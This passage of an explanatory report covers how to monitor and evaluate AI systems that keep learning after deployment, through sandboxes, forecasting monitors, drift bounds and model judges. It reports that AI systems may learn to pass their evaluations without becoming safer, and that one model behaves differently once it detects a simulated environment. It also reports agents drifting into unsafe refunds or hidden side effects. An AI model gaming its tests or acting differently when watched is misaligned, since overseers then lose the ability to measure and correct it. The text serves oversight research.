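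(990 × 0.1% + 10 × 50%) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.6%

No copy has a rate close to 0.6%. That figure is six times too high for most users and more than 80 times too low for users of the ten bad copies. Those ten copies cause about 83% of all unsafe events.

The average can also improve without any copy becoming safer. If people mostly stop using the bad copies, and use them only a tenth as much as before, the rate over all interactions falls to 0.15%. An average per copy would stay at 0.6%.

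Testing a few copies is likely to miss the problem. A random sample of 20 has about an 82% chance of containing no bad copies. Testers would need to check about 260 of the 1,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

The spread between copies also affects the remedy. If the average rises to 1.1% because ten more copies have gone bad, the company can reset those ten. If every copy has become half a point worse, the problem is probably in how they all learn. Composer's users all share one model, so its weights don't diverge between users, but a bad update reaches everyone.

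### Mapping behaviour before release

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying many possible paths before release, in what they call trajectory elicitation sandboxes. Evaluators would run copies of a system through long series of sessions. They could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. Replaying old conversations would not be enough, because users respond to how the system behaves. For example, customers who discover that an agent gives easy refunds will request more of them.

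At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning and run ordinary safety tests. Together, the results would show what behaviour the system can learn, how likely it is to learn that behaviour through normal use, and how much effort an attacker would need to induce it.

The same runs could train a monitor for deployed copies. Each run provides examples of a system's state, the inputs that followed and its later test results. The monitor would learn from these to forecast outcomes such as the chance that a copy will stop refusing dangerous requests within its next 50 sessions. A good forecast could help prevent some of the harm, whereas CUSUM and other sequential tests respond to events that have already happened. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early example of such forecasting for changes within one conversation, but none for changes to memory or weights.

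They also explain that the plan could fail if the system is chaotic, like the weather, because tiny differences would grow until prediction became impossible. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent collapsed after a single refund, which suggests that small events can matter a great deal.

A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the sandbox may reveal only some of them. If 300 sandbox runs all end safely, the true rate of bad endings could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For a product with a million copies, 1% is 10,000 copies. The calculation assumes that the sandbox resembles real use and that the system behaves the same way in both. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Cursor's Composer 2, said that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from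 a real one and behaves differently in the simulated one.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to build systems that are easier to predict, for example by limiting how much experience a system can accumulate or by pausing its learning when forecasts become unreliable. A research model described in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) shows a simple way to set such a limit. It edits its own weights but starts every session from the original ones, so changes cannot build up, but improvements are lost too.

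### Drift bounds and new tests

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a limit on how far a deployed system may move from the version that evaluators tested. Exceeding the limit would automatically trigger a new evaluation. Developers would also keep detailed logs of what the system had learned, so that investigators could trace a change in behaviour to its cause. The Initiative acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

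A drift bound needs a measure of distance. Chen and colleagues propose one that compares a system's decisions on a fixed set of safety questions:

boundary drift at time t = distance between the decisions at release and the decisions at time t

If drift is measured as the share of decisions that have changed, a system that changes 10 out of 100 decisions has a drift of 10%. The figure is the same whether the system now accepts ten dangerous requests it used to refuse or refuses ten it used to accept. Overseers who want to limit harm therefore also need to know the direction of the change. Otherwise, a system that becomes safer could set off the same alarm as one that becomes more dangerous.

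As with updates to medical software, comparing each version with the first keeps small losses from building up unnoticed. But a short set of questions will usually miss rare failures. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each question has about a 90% chance of passing all the questions in a set of 100.

### Tests that teach and harms that nobody records

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a system that learns from every interaction will also learn from its evaluations, and may get better at passing them without becoming safer. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a temporary copy and then deleting it. Deleting the copy does not help if developers use the same tests to decide which updates to keep. With 140 updates a month, some will pass by luck or because they suit those particular questions.

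Repeated safety tests are also expensive, which is why Zhao and colleagues let the ReasoningBank agents learn from only 106 web tasks instead of 812. A sandbox with 1,000 runs, ten checkpoints per run and 500 questions per checkpoint would require five million test answers for one version of a product.

The hardest problem may be that many harms leave no clear signal. In the refund example, the customer was happy and the rating was high, but the company lost money. Duan and colleagues give another example from a simulated sushi restaurant, where an agent has to reach its destination without disturbing the food on a conveyor belt. Two updates produce the same score in the same number of steps, so a check based only on those figures can't detect that one of them knocks the sushi out of place. The researchers therefore show both sequences of actions to another model and ask whether the proposed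 update is riskier than the alternative. They tested this with nine models as judges, using a standard measure of detection accuracy on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The average rose from 0.762 to 0.940 in the simulated worlds, and from 0.681 to 0.826 in customer-service conversations, where harm is harder to define.

Even an accurate judge can give a misleading rate when harm is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 interactions are unsafe. A judge that catches 90% of unsafe interactions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones would flag about 109, roughly eleven times the true number. If the true number then doubled to 20, the judge's count would rise to only about 118. Checking a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand can correct for such errors, but the sample has to be large enough to contain some unsafe interactions.

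### Do the methods for constrained problems carry over?

Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that CMDPs carry over cleanly to general-purpose models. They give this only one sentence and no detailed argument, but there are good reasons to share much of their doubt. A memory adds to a state that already almost never repeats. It is also meant to carry information between episodes, whereas many of the proofs rely on a fresh start. The proofs also assume that the system observes a cost, and in the refund and sushi examples it doesn't.

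The objection is weaker for training methods. Developers can already use the Lagrangian penalty to limit a language model's average safety cost, without most of the guarantees. But this training uses a fixed set of prompts before release, so it is not evidence that the penalty would keep a system within its limit while its users and memories change.

The objection hardly applies to the measures, which need only a labelled log and, to measure violation, a limit. Cheng and colleagues counted unsafe outcomes over their whole stream of tasks without modelling how one task led to the next. Overseers of a deployed agent could do the same every month, but without the assumptions of a CMDP they would have no proven bound on the next month's count.
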